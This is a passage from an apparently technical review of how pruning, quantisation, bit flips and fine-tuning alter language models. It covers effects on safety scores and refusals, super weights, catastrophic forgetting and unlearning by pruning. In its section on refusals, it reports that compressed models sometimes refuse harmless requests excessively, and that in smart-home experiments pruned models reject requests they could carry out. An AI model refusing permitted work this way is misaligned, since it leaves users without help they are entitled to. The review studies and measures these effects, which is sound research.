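| | Low-Rank Clone | 96 | 72 | 124 | 102 | 95 |

Quantisation preserved robustness best, but no method was safest on every measure. AWQ did well on most measures but had the lowest fairness score of any method tested on Llama.

Across 17 combinations of model and method, those that kept more of their general ability also kept more of their robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation for safety was −0.04, and the correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant. A moderate relationship could easily go undetected with so few combinations, but these results don't support judging safety from accuracy.

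The safety score is itself an average that can hide a loss. When Wanda removed two weights in every four from Llama, the score was 95.7. It averages three results, each as a percentage of the original:

1. Refusal of requests for harmful help fell to 68%, from 87.0% of requests to 59.5%.
2. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, rose to 105%.
3. The score on harmless requests that look dangerous rose to 114%.

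The jailbreak results need particular caution. The judging program's verdict matched a human's on only 8 of 13 sampled answers. Some versions of the same model also have scores that are identical to two decimal places, which is unlikely with 1,300 prompts. For example, three versions of Qwen all score 35.00, and these make up most of Qwen's low safety scores in the table.

### Refusals after pruning

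Refusal behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights, so compression may remove it while leaving most other abilities in place. Evidence from particular models is mixed.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Other abilities also fell sharply, and the pruned models could do almost no mathematics. The scoring program searched for typical refusal phrases, so it would have counted an incoherent reply to an unsafe prompt as a failure to refuse. Part of the fall in refusals may therefore be due to general damage to the models.

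Retraining changed the refusal of harmless prompts as well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the "balanced" score, which averages the refusal of unsafe prompts and the acceptance of harmless ones, barely registered a large change:

| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Pruned, then retrained without refusal examples | 50% | 6% | 72% |

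When the retraining data included refusals written by the original model, the pruned model relearned the original's excessive caution and refused 59% of harmless prompts.

Pruning can also make a model refuse too often. In the smart-home experiments, heavily pruned models rejected many requests they could have carried out. In other cases, pruned models still refuse most harmful requests. In UniComp's test of such requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 87% to 80% after SparseGPT removed half its weights, and it stayed at 87% after rounding with AWQ. The two distilled versions refused only 36% of the requests.

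Pruning can even strengthen refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one dataset from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effect on refusals evidently depends on which weights pruning removes and on any training that follows, so each pruned model needs its own test.

### Minimum checks before release

These checks come on top of the tests of general ability, and all of them need the original model for comparison.

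1. Before testing, write down the largest acceptable loss on each measure, including the worst acceptable result for any one group.
2. Give both models the same examples and count how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If the models answer with some randomness, run the original twice to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Break the errors down by class, language and group of people. Report actual error rates as well as relative changes, and keep false alarms separate from misses.
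4. Sort the examples by how much the pruned model's error increased, and read the top 100.
5. Test the unusual inputs that users are likely to send, such as misspelt text, noisy images, specialist subjects and misleading wording.
6. Ask questions about people that the given information can't answer. Report the shares of stereotyped, opposite and "unknown" answers separately.
7. Test harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and report the two refusal rates separately. Read a sample of the replies to tell real refusals from incoherent text.
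8. Run the whole set on the exact version for release, after any retraining or rounding.

The number of examples limits what these checks can detect. Even if a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

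## Diagnosing a model whose weights were damaged or overwritten

Weights can change without anyone choosing which ones. Rounding alters almost all weights slightly, a memory fault can alter one enormously, and later training changes many together. A model usually still works after small, unrelated errors, even when they affect every weight. One huge error can ruin it, and so can many small changes in the same direction. Comparing the model with an undamaged copy will usually reveal the cause, which determines the repair.

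### Why most damage is absorbed

An output might be the sum of 4,096 products, each a weight times an input. If the products have a typical size of 1 and random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √4,096, or 64. Setting one weight to zero changes the output by about 1/64 of its typical size, or 1.6%. Random errors of 5% in every weight also partly cancel, so together they change the sum by about 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, which is only 5% of its typical size.

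*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each stored bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. If that applied to every weight in the attention and feed-forward blocks, each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Flipping a single bit reproduced some of these collapses.

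### What one flipped bit does

The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores a number as one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits $e$ and seven fraction bits $f$, which stand for

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

The weight 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 126$ and $f = 0$. The older format float16 uses five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The table shows what 0.5 becomes when one bit flips.

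| Flipped bit | bfloat16 | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a typical bfloat16 weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit shrinks it almost to zero, which effectively prunes it. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. That bit is zero in every bfloat16 weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it would make almost any weight in a model enormous or turn it into an invalid number.

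In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in Llama 3.2 1B while it answered questions. Flips in the sign and fraction bits did little harm until they affected about one bit in 100,000. When only the highest exponent bits were flipped, at an average of 1.5 flips per run, accuracy fell almost to guessing in 10 of 100 runs, or roughly one failure per 15 flips. Nearly all of these flips hit activations, which outnumbered weights by 156 to 1. The failure rate for weights may well be higher, because a damaged weight affects every input until someone reloads the model, while a damaged activation affects only one calculation.

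Integer weights are safer because a single bit flip can change them only by a limited amount. If an 8-bit weight has steps of 0.01, the largest change comes from flipping its highest bit, which moves it by 128 steps, or 1.28. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) rates integer formats as more resilient than floating-point ones, but reports that a flip in the shared scale, the number that converts integers back into weights, can still be very damaging. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which tested faults in calculations rather than in stored weights, ranks integers as the most able to recover, followed by float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16.

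Data-centre graphics processors also store check bits. According to Ko and colleagues, these typically correct any single flipped bit in a 256-bit block and detect most larger errors. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware could not correct, an average of one every 18 hours. Those errors stopped the job instead of silently changing the model. Silent corruption is a more plausible cause of a model's damage if the memory had no such checks.

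### Single weights that a model cannot lose

A weight can also be critical because of its position. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared setting one weight in an early feed-forward block of Llama 7B to zero with removing 7,000 other weights chosen for their size, some of them larger than that one.

| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
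|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Most of the remaining 35.1% comes from guessing on multiple-choice questions. On a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The super weight multiplies an unusually large input, which produces a huge activation in one coordinate of the residual stream. This activation persists throughout the network, at the same position whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks the activation by 75% and shifts probability towards common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

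Yu's team then restored the huge activation while leaving the weight at zero. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss. Two of the seven scores in that test match the original model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, the activation explains only part of the weight's importance.

Super weights can be found with a single prompt:

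1. Run the prompt and record the largest input and the largest output of the second matrix in every feed-forward block.
2. Look for a layer where both are far larger than elsewhere. The positions of the large output and the large input give the weight's row and column.
3. Set that weight to zero and repeat until the spikes disappear.

Most of the models tested had no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six. In the two instruction-tuned models checked, the super weights were in the same places as in the pretrained versions.

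The follow-up paper *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at the published positions. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that super weights are not universal, but the weights removed from those five models were selected by size, not by activation spikes. The result shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but it does not establish whether those five models have any.

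The same study found that training only the highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B cut accuracy from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though in only one run. Copying back the original value of a damaged super weight is therefore safer than training that weight alone.

Other researchers have found larger parts that are just as critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing three neurons made a model with 72 billion weights collapse. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that silencing four specific neurons did the same to a model that handles images and text, while silencing four random ones did almost nothing. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few critical experts,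 which were the same in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Why some models tolerate rounding better

Simple rounding spreads a fixed number of levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group. Four bits give 16 levels. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the levels are 0.013 apart and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.007. Adding one weight of 2.0 widens the gaps to 0.14, and every other weight is rounded to either −0.1 or 0.04. Yu and colleagues therefore set the super weight aside, limit the other extreme values, round everything else, and put the super weight back at full precision.

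Training also affects how much harm rounding does. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded hundreds of checkpoints from open models to 3 or 4 bits and measured the relative increase in loss. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, this increase stayed roughly the same for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall, even though the unrounded model was still improving.

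Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues had earlier attributed the rounding error to the amount of training data. To separate the effect of data from that of the learning-rate schedule, Catalan-Tatjer's team trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points, up to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error after each reduction was about the same, regardless of how much data the team had used. In a model with 70 million weights, the error still grew with more data, but more slowly than under the schedule used in the earlier work. The learning-rate schedule had therefore distorted the earlier results, though the amount of data may also have some effect.

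Their proposed explanation is curvature. As in Optimal Brain Damage, the rise in loss is about half the curvature times the square of the change in the weight. Suppose rounding moves a weight by 0.02 in a model where the curvature is 100, and by 0.01 in another where it is 1,000. The loss rises by 0.02 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although the first weight moved twice as far. In the real models, higher learning rates likewise left the rounded weights further from the originals, but in a flatter region where the move raised the loss less. The link between learning rate and curvature is a correlation, though, and the cause could lie elsewhere.

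Three changes to training reduced the error:

- **A higher peak learning rate.** Of two rates that gave similar loss before rounding, the higher one gave the better rounded model.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** At 3 bits, an average of checkpoints from the constant phase beat every model trained with a falling learning rate, although it was worse before rounding.
- **Stronger weight decay.** This helped when the loss before rounding was about the same, but it had less effect than the learning rate.

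The controlled experiments used small models, so anyone planning to release a rounded model should round a few checkpoints during their own trial runs. If rounding badly degrades a finished model, checkpoints from before the learning rate fell are also worth testing.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The weight changes from this training do more harm than random noise of the same size because they don't cancel. Gradient steps move many weights together in the combination that changes the output most effectively, and nothing in the new data penalises damage to other abilities. Ordinary pretraining also overwrites individual examples, but fine-tuning on a narrow task can remove whole skills.

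In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then repaired the model by undoing selected weight changes.

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the new task | 81.9% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
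| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 65.9% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 59.1% | 0% | 59.8% |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 43.9% | 23.1% | 46.2% |

The model gained 7 points on one task but lost nearly all of its ability on the other tasks listed. The damage varied with the fine-tuning task. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, the model still scored 49.0% on GSM8K.

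The repair starts by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Each change $\Delta w$ to an original weight $w$ then gets the score

$$S = |\Delta w| - \overline{|w|}\,\frac{|\Delta w|}{|w|} = |\Delta w|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|w|}}{|w|}\right)$$

where $\overline{|w|}$ is the average size of the original weights in that matrix. The method keeps the changes with the highest scores and returns all other weights to their original values. Suppose the average size is 0.02. A change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.04 scores 0.0005. A change of 0.002 to a weight of 0.01 scores −0.002, so the method would undo it first, even though it is the larger change. The method needs no data and no training, only both sets of weights.

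Some evidence supports penalizing changes that are large relative to the original weight. On a different task, Huang and colleagues kept half of the changes and measured average accuracy on the four general tests. Accuracy was 57.7% when they kept the largest changes in absolute terms and 35.5% when they kept the largest relative to the original weight. But keeping only the largest 10% in absolute terms gave 61.8%, close to the original model's 62.0%. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from restoring most of the original weights, and the special score mainly helps to preserve the new task.

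Training a small adapter on RTE instead of all the weights largely avoided the problem, with a GSM8K score of 78.9%, but improved RTE performance less. Training an adapter on medical questions lowered the GSM8K score to 70.9%. Undoing 3% of the adapter's changes brought it back to 78.1% and lowered the medical score by less than a point.

### Lost or only suppressed?

The recovery to 79.2% came from copying original weights back, so it would have happened even if fine-tuning had erased the model's mathematical skill completely. It therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had the skill, but it does show that the model can learn the new task with far fewer changes than ordinary fine-tuning makes.

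Matching scores from two quite different models suggest suppression. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B both scored 7.5% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on RTE, and both scored 2.12% after fine-tuning on a reading task. Both models may have been giving the same short stock answers in the style of the new task, and some of these happened to be right. A score of exactly zero on programming would fit this too. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't include the answers and a copying error could also explain the match. Reading twenty of the answers would probably have settled the question.

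### A diagnostic order

**Compare the weights with a known copy.** A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Storing one for each matrix when a model is released makes later checks cheap. Where the hashes differ, the pattern of differences points to the cause:

| Cause | Difference from the known copy |
|---|---|
| Flipped bits | A few weights differ, usually by a power of two or in sign, and the rest are identical |
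| Rounding | Almost all weights differ slightly, and each group contains only a few distinct values |
| Random noise | Almost all weights differ, with no pattern |
| Later training | Many weights differ by related amounts, often more in some layers than others |

If only a few weights differ, restoring their original values completes the repair. Checking whether any of them is a super weight is also worthwhile.

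*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates the fault by running the damaged model and a clean copy on the same text and comparing their activations after each layer. The first layer where the activations clearly diverge contains the fault. After fine-tuning, every layer may differ, so a better test in that case is to put the original layers back one at a time and see which one restores the lost skill.

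Karamat and colleagues locate a damaged layer without a clean copy of the model by multiplying each layer's contribution to the residual stream by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. In a damaged layer, amplifying the contribution raises the loss sharply and reducing it lowers the loss. The method found the right layer in all eight single-fault tests on two Llama models. Switching that layer off raised MMLU accuracy from 3.2% to 51.0% in the smaller model, which had scored 61.0% before the damage. However, they chose the bit flips that would do the most harm, and milder faults will be harder to find.

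The damaged model should answer the same questions twice, first with no examples in the prompt and then with three or four solved ones. It should write full answers because, as *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) explains, an error in one generated token can affect all the later ones. If examples restore most of the accuracy, the skill is still there and fine-tuning has changed how the model responds to a prompt. If they don't, the tests for demoted answers used on pruned models can still detect knowledge that the model no longer expresses.

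**The last test is to retrain copies of the damaged model briefly and time their recovery.** It comes last because training changes the weights being diagnosed. A suitable trial trains one copy on a few hundred worked examples of the missing skill and a second copy on the same number from another subject, measuring both copies' accuracy on new questions that need the missing skill every few steps. If the skill returns in both copies, the training can't have retaught it, and the problem was probably the form of the answers. If it returns quickly in only the first, much of the skill probably survived in the weights. If it returns slowly, at about the pace of a skill the original model never had, that suggests the skill is gone, and restoring the original weights will take less work than teaching it again.

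## Removing chosen knowledge by pruning

Sometimes an engineer wants a model to lose one body of knowledge, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted passage, and keep everything else. Researchers call this unlearning. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary pruning doesn't target any particular knowledge. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would work, but it takes too much compute for large models. Pruning takes far less and can sharply reduce how often a model produces the unwanted material, but there is little evidence that it removes the material from the weights.

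### Scoring neurons on two sets of data

The usual method needs a forget set, which exemplifies what the model should lose, and a retain set, which exemplifies what it should keep. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron $n$ by

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I$ is the neuron's importance for that set, usually its average absolute activation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

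Suppose the aim is to remove coding ability, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A neuron whose activation averages 0.9 on code and 0.3 on ordinary text scores 2.9, while one that averages 2.0 on both scores 1.0. The method removes the first neuron before the second, even though the second is more active on code. A nearly inactive neuron that averages 0.01 on code and 0.001 on text scores 0.9, but would score 10 without $\epsilon$.

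The procedure is:

1. Collect both sets and hold back part of each for testing. The retain set should include close neighbours of the unwanted knowledge. *GRACE* (2026) distinguishes direct neighbours, which concern the same entity, from indirect ones in the same domain.
2. Run both sets through the model and score every neuron.
3. Set the incoming and outgoing weights of the top-scoring 2% to zero.
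4. Measure accuracy on the held-back examples from both sets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has lost enough of the unwanted ability, or until the loss on the retain set reaches a limit fixed in advance.

Scoring again after each round works slightly better than removing everything at once, probably because other neurons can take over from the ones already removed.

In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, pruning to remove knowledge of code cut next-token accuracy on code by about 35% and on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code was cut by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

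Removing feed-forward neurons was more selective than removing attention neurons in three of the four models compared. The exception, Pythia, was the only one trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons specialise, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Later versions of the ratio

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the ratio to models that handle images and text. Their method, MANU, scores neurons on inputs with and without an image, because a model may forget a person when shown a photograph but still answer questions that use the person's name. They trained the models on invented personal profiles and then tried to remove a tenth of the profiles. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

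| Neurons removed | Profiles to forget | The same, with altered images and wording | Profiles to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 35.5% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 32.9% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Raising the pruning rate from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the profiles the model was meant to forget and by 10.7 points on those it was meant to keep. At 10%, the model was no more accurate on the second group than on the first.

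MANU's scoring can also miss neurons that matter a great deal for the unwanted profile. Three of its four importance measures compare a neuron's activity with and without an image, so a neuron that is equally active in both cases scores about zero on them.

Other recent work confirms that preserving the remaining knowledge needs as much attention as removing the chosen knowledge. *Forget-It-All* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, found that image quality fell unless it spared neurons that many concepts share. *PruneForget* (2026) compares methods on a small ten-class image classifier. Un-pruning and LLM-Eraser both made the network forget one class completely, but accuracy on the remaining training images was 99.95% after Un-pruning and 78.5% after LLM-Eraser.

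The ratio can guide training instead of pruning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) compares the size of each layer's gradient on the two sets and retrains only the layers with the highest ratio.

### Removing attention heads to reduce memorisation

Memorised text is easier to test than knowledge, because a program can check for exact copies. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave three models the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens of passages the models had memorised, and counted how often each model reproduced the next 16, 32 or 50 tokens exactly. They used 20,000 passages for each of two Pythia models and about 5,000 for GPT-2-XL.

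They chose the heads without using the memorised passages at all. They gave each head an on-off gate and trained only the gates, with the loss

$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

Here $L_{\text{gated}}$ and $L_{\text{original}}$ are the model's losses on ordinary text with and without the gates. The value $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ lies between 0 and 1, and head $h$ stays on if it is above 0.5. The second term pushes every gate towards off, and the first counters this when predictions get worse. The heads that end up off are the ones the model doesn't need for ordinary text.

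As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and the number of passages reproduced with 32-token prompts.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, unpruned | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
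| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Passages, unpruned | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

Random pruning made GPT-2-XL reproduce even fewer passages than careful pruning did, but it also destroyed the model's general ability. A network that can't predict ordinary text can't reproduce its training data either, so a low count of reproduced passages is useful only alongside a measure of general ability. In the Pythia models, removing the chosen heads reduced memorisation more than random pruning did in five of six comparisons.

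The GPT-2-XL control needs rechecking because it appears to contain a copying error. A second experiment removed only 558 heads, chosen using a different benchmark, but the paper reports exactly the same three random-pruning counts as for the first.

The improvement in perplexity is also narrow evidence, because it was measured on the same benchmark used to choose the heads. Nobody tested factual recall or long prompts.

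Counting exact copies exaggerates how much the model has lost. GPT-2-XL still reproduced 8.5% of the passages exactly. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 92.6% of the time would reproduce 32-token passages at that rate (0.926³² ≈ 0.085), so most of each passage could still be there. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that other ways of generating text might still reveal the passages. They call the method a mitigation, not unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged and switches the heads off only when the model runs.

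### Separating memorised text by curvature

Removing a neuron or an attention head removes everything it does. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead remove directions, which are patterns of change across all the weights in a matrix. A direction's curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along it.

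For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in a few directions, because a small change along them spoils the recitation. These directions differ between passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 999 examples. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction and only 0.1 in the second. A direction with low average curvature can therefore matter a great deal to very few inputs.

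The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each feed-forward matrix $W$, record the incoming activations $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its output.
2. Average the products $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over all tokens, and find the eigenvectors of each result. These are perpendicular directions $v_j$ on the input side and $u_i$ on the output side, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
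3. Rewrite $W$ as a sum of parts $C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. The estimated curvature of each part is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the parts with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, set the other $C_{ij}$ to zero and rebuild the matrix.

The zeros are in the rewritten form, so the rebuilt matrix is still dense and the model is no smaller.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B and compared the result with that of BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to remove.

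| | Original | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web text reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Memorised historical quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 23.59 | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on similar web text but not on quotations, so it worked much worse on quotations. The curvature edit doesn't need a forget set to choose the directions, although the researchers used memorised examples to decide which layers to edit.

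The edit also damaged some abilities far more than others:

| Task | Original | After the curvature edit |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% |
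| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% in relative terms for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

The model may have memorised sums as it memorises passages, or exact calculation may use specialised directions that few other inputs need. Merullo and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. In either case, low average curvature identifies rarely used parts of the weights, some of which are worth keeping.

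The method separated memorised errors from other knowledge in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. In similar classifiers, stronger weight decay generally made memorised and ordinary images easier to tell apart by this method.

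Curvature is less informative about individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, and found that this measurement could not be used to determine how many copies of a particular example were in the training data.

### Asking in other words

A fact has been removed from a model only if the weights no longer depend on it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had fully unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the usual randomness of training. Nobody can check this directly, so engineers rely on tests that can only show that a removal failed.

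The easiest way to test whether pruning has removed knowledge is to reword the questions. MANU passes this test, since removing 2% of the neurons lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on the original questions and 10.2 on the altered ones. Such tests need a comparison with the unpruned model. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), one fine-tuned model scored 0.77 on a set of questions and 0.47 on paraphrases of them. The score measures overlap with the expected wording, so it can be low on paraphrases even if the model has forgotten nothing.

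Related facts need testing too, because a model may be able to work out the deleted fact from them. For example, a model that has lost the name of a woman's brother may still know that she is that man's sister. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) removed such supporting facts along with the deleted one, using further training rather than pruning. With the same number of examples, this improved forgetting under all five methods tested, but it always harmed nearby knowledge.

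### Relearning as a test

Even if the pruned model gets every question wrong, pruning may only have made the right answers less likely, not erased the knowledge. Measuring how fast the ability returns during further training can show what remains, as it can with damaged models.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the half of DistilBERT's neurons most strongly associated with place names. The model's score on labelling names in text fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers were doing much of what the pruned neurons had done.

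This shows that the network could rebuild the concept quickly, but not that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining data taught the task again. The choice of neurons is also doubtful, because in a second model, DistilGPT2, pruning the same number at random did more damage than pruning the supposed place-name neurons.

Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without a baseline, such as the time a model that never learned the fact would need. They avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from those. For example, the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another.

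For historical dates and general exam questions, retraining on some of the unlearned facts brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same training. The three unlearning methods tested were all based on further training. Pochinkov and Schoots had hoped that pruning would be more likely to erase a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not test relearning because of its cost.

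Facts that a model learned recently may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, and two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. MANU's profiles were also invented and taught by fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. These networks took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new network took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression caused by fine-tuning.

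A better baseline is a model trained from the start without the unwanted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning tends to bring content back in a model that unlearned it but not in one that never saw it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) likewise found that erased concepts could return after training on unrelated material. One proposed explanation is that erasure often leaves the weights close to their old values, so a small disturbance can reverse it. Most teams can't retrain a large model for comparison, but they can first test the removal method on a small model trained with the data and compare the result with a small model trained without it.

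### Knowledge spread over many weights

Researchers still dispute where a network stores a given fact, but these experiments make a single, separable location unlikely for most knowledge. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro identified different sets of heads with their two benchmarks, and removing either set suppressed the same memorised passages, so no small group of heads held them. The curvature edit could not remove recitation without also harming arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, which apparently use some of the same directions.

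Pruning any part therefore removes some wanted knowledge too, and the remaining parts may hold enough of the unwanted knowledge for later training to rebuild it. Pruning is a reasonable way to make a model recite less, provided the engineer repeats the tests after every later fine-tuning. The only dependable way to keep material out of the weights entirely is to leave it out of the training data.

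## Making a network easier to interpret by removing connections

In small transformers trained with about 99% or more of their weights at zero, researchers have traced, connection by connection, how the model does a few simple tasks. Training such a model takes far more computation than training an ordinary one of the same ability. There is little evidence that pruning an ordinary model after training makes it easier to interpret.

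### Why fewer connections should help

A neuron that reads from 2,048 channels (coordinates) of the residual stream has 2,048 incoming weights, and a complete explanation of the neuron has to account for all of them. If 99% of the weights are zero, only about 20 are left to explain.

Limiting the number of weights also discourages superposition, the overlap between features that makes ordinary networks hard to interpret. A feature spread over 100 channels needs at least 100 weights to write it and another 100 to read it. Storing the same feature in a single channel takes one weight to write and one to read, which leaves at least 198 weights for other uses.

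Overlapping features also create interference weights, which connect two features only because they share channels. According to the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, keeping most weights at zero is a straightforward way to prevent interference weights, but it makes training require a lot of compute.

### Training with most weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code as follows:

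1. Start with a dense network and take an ordinary AdamW step.
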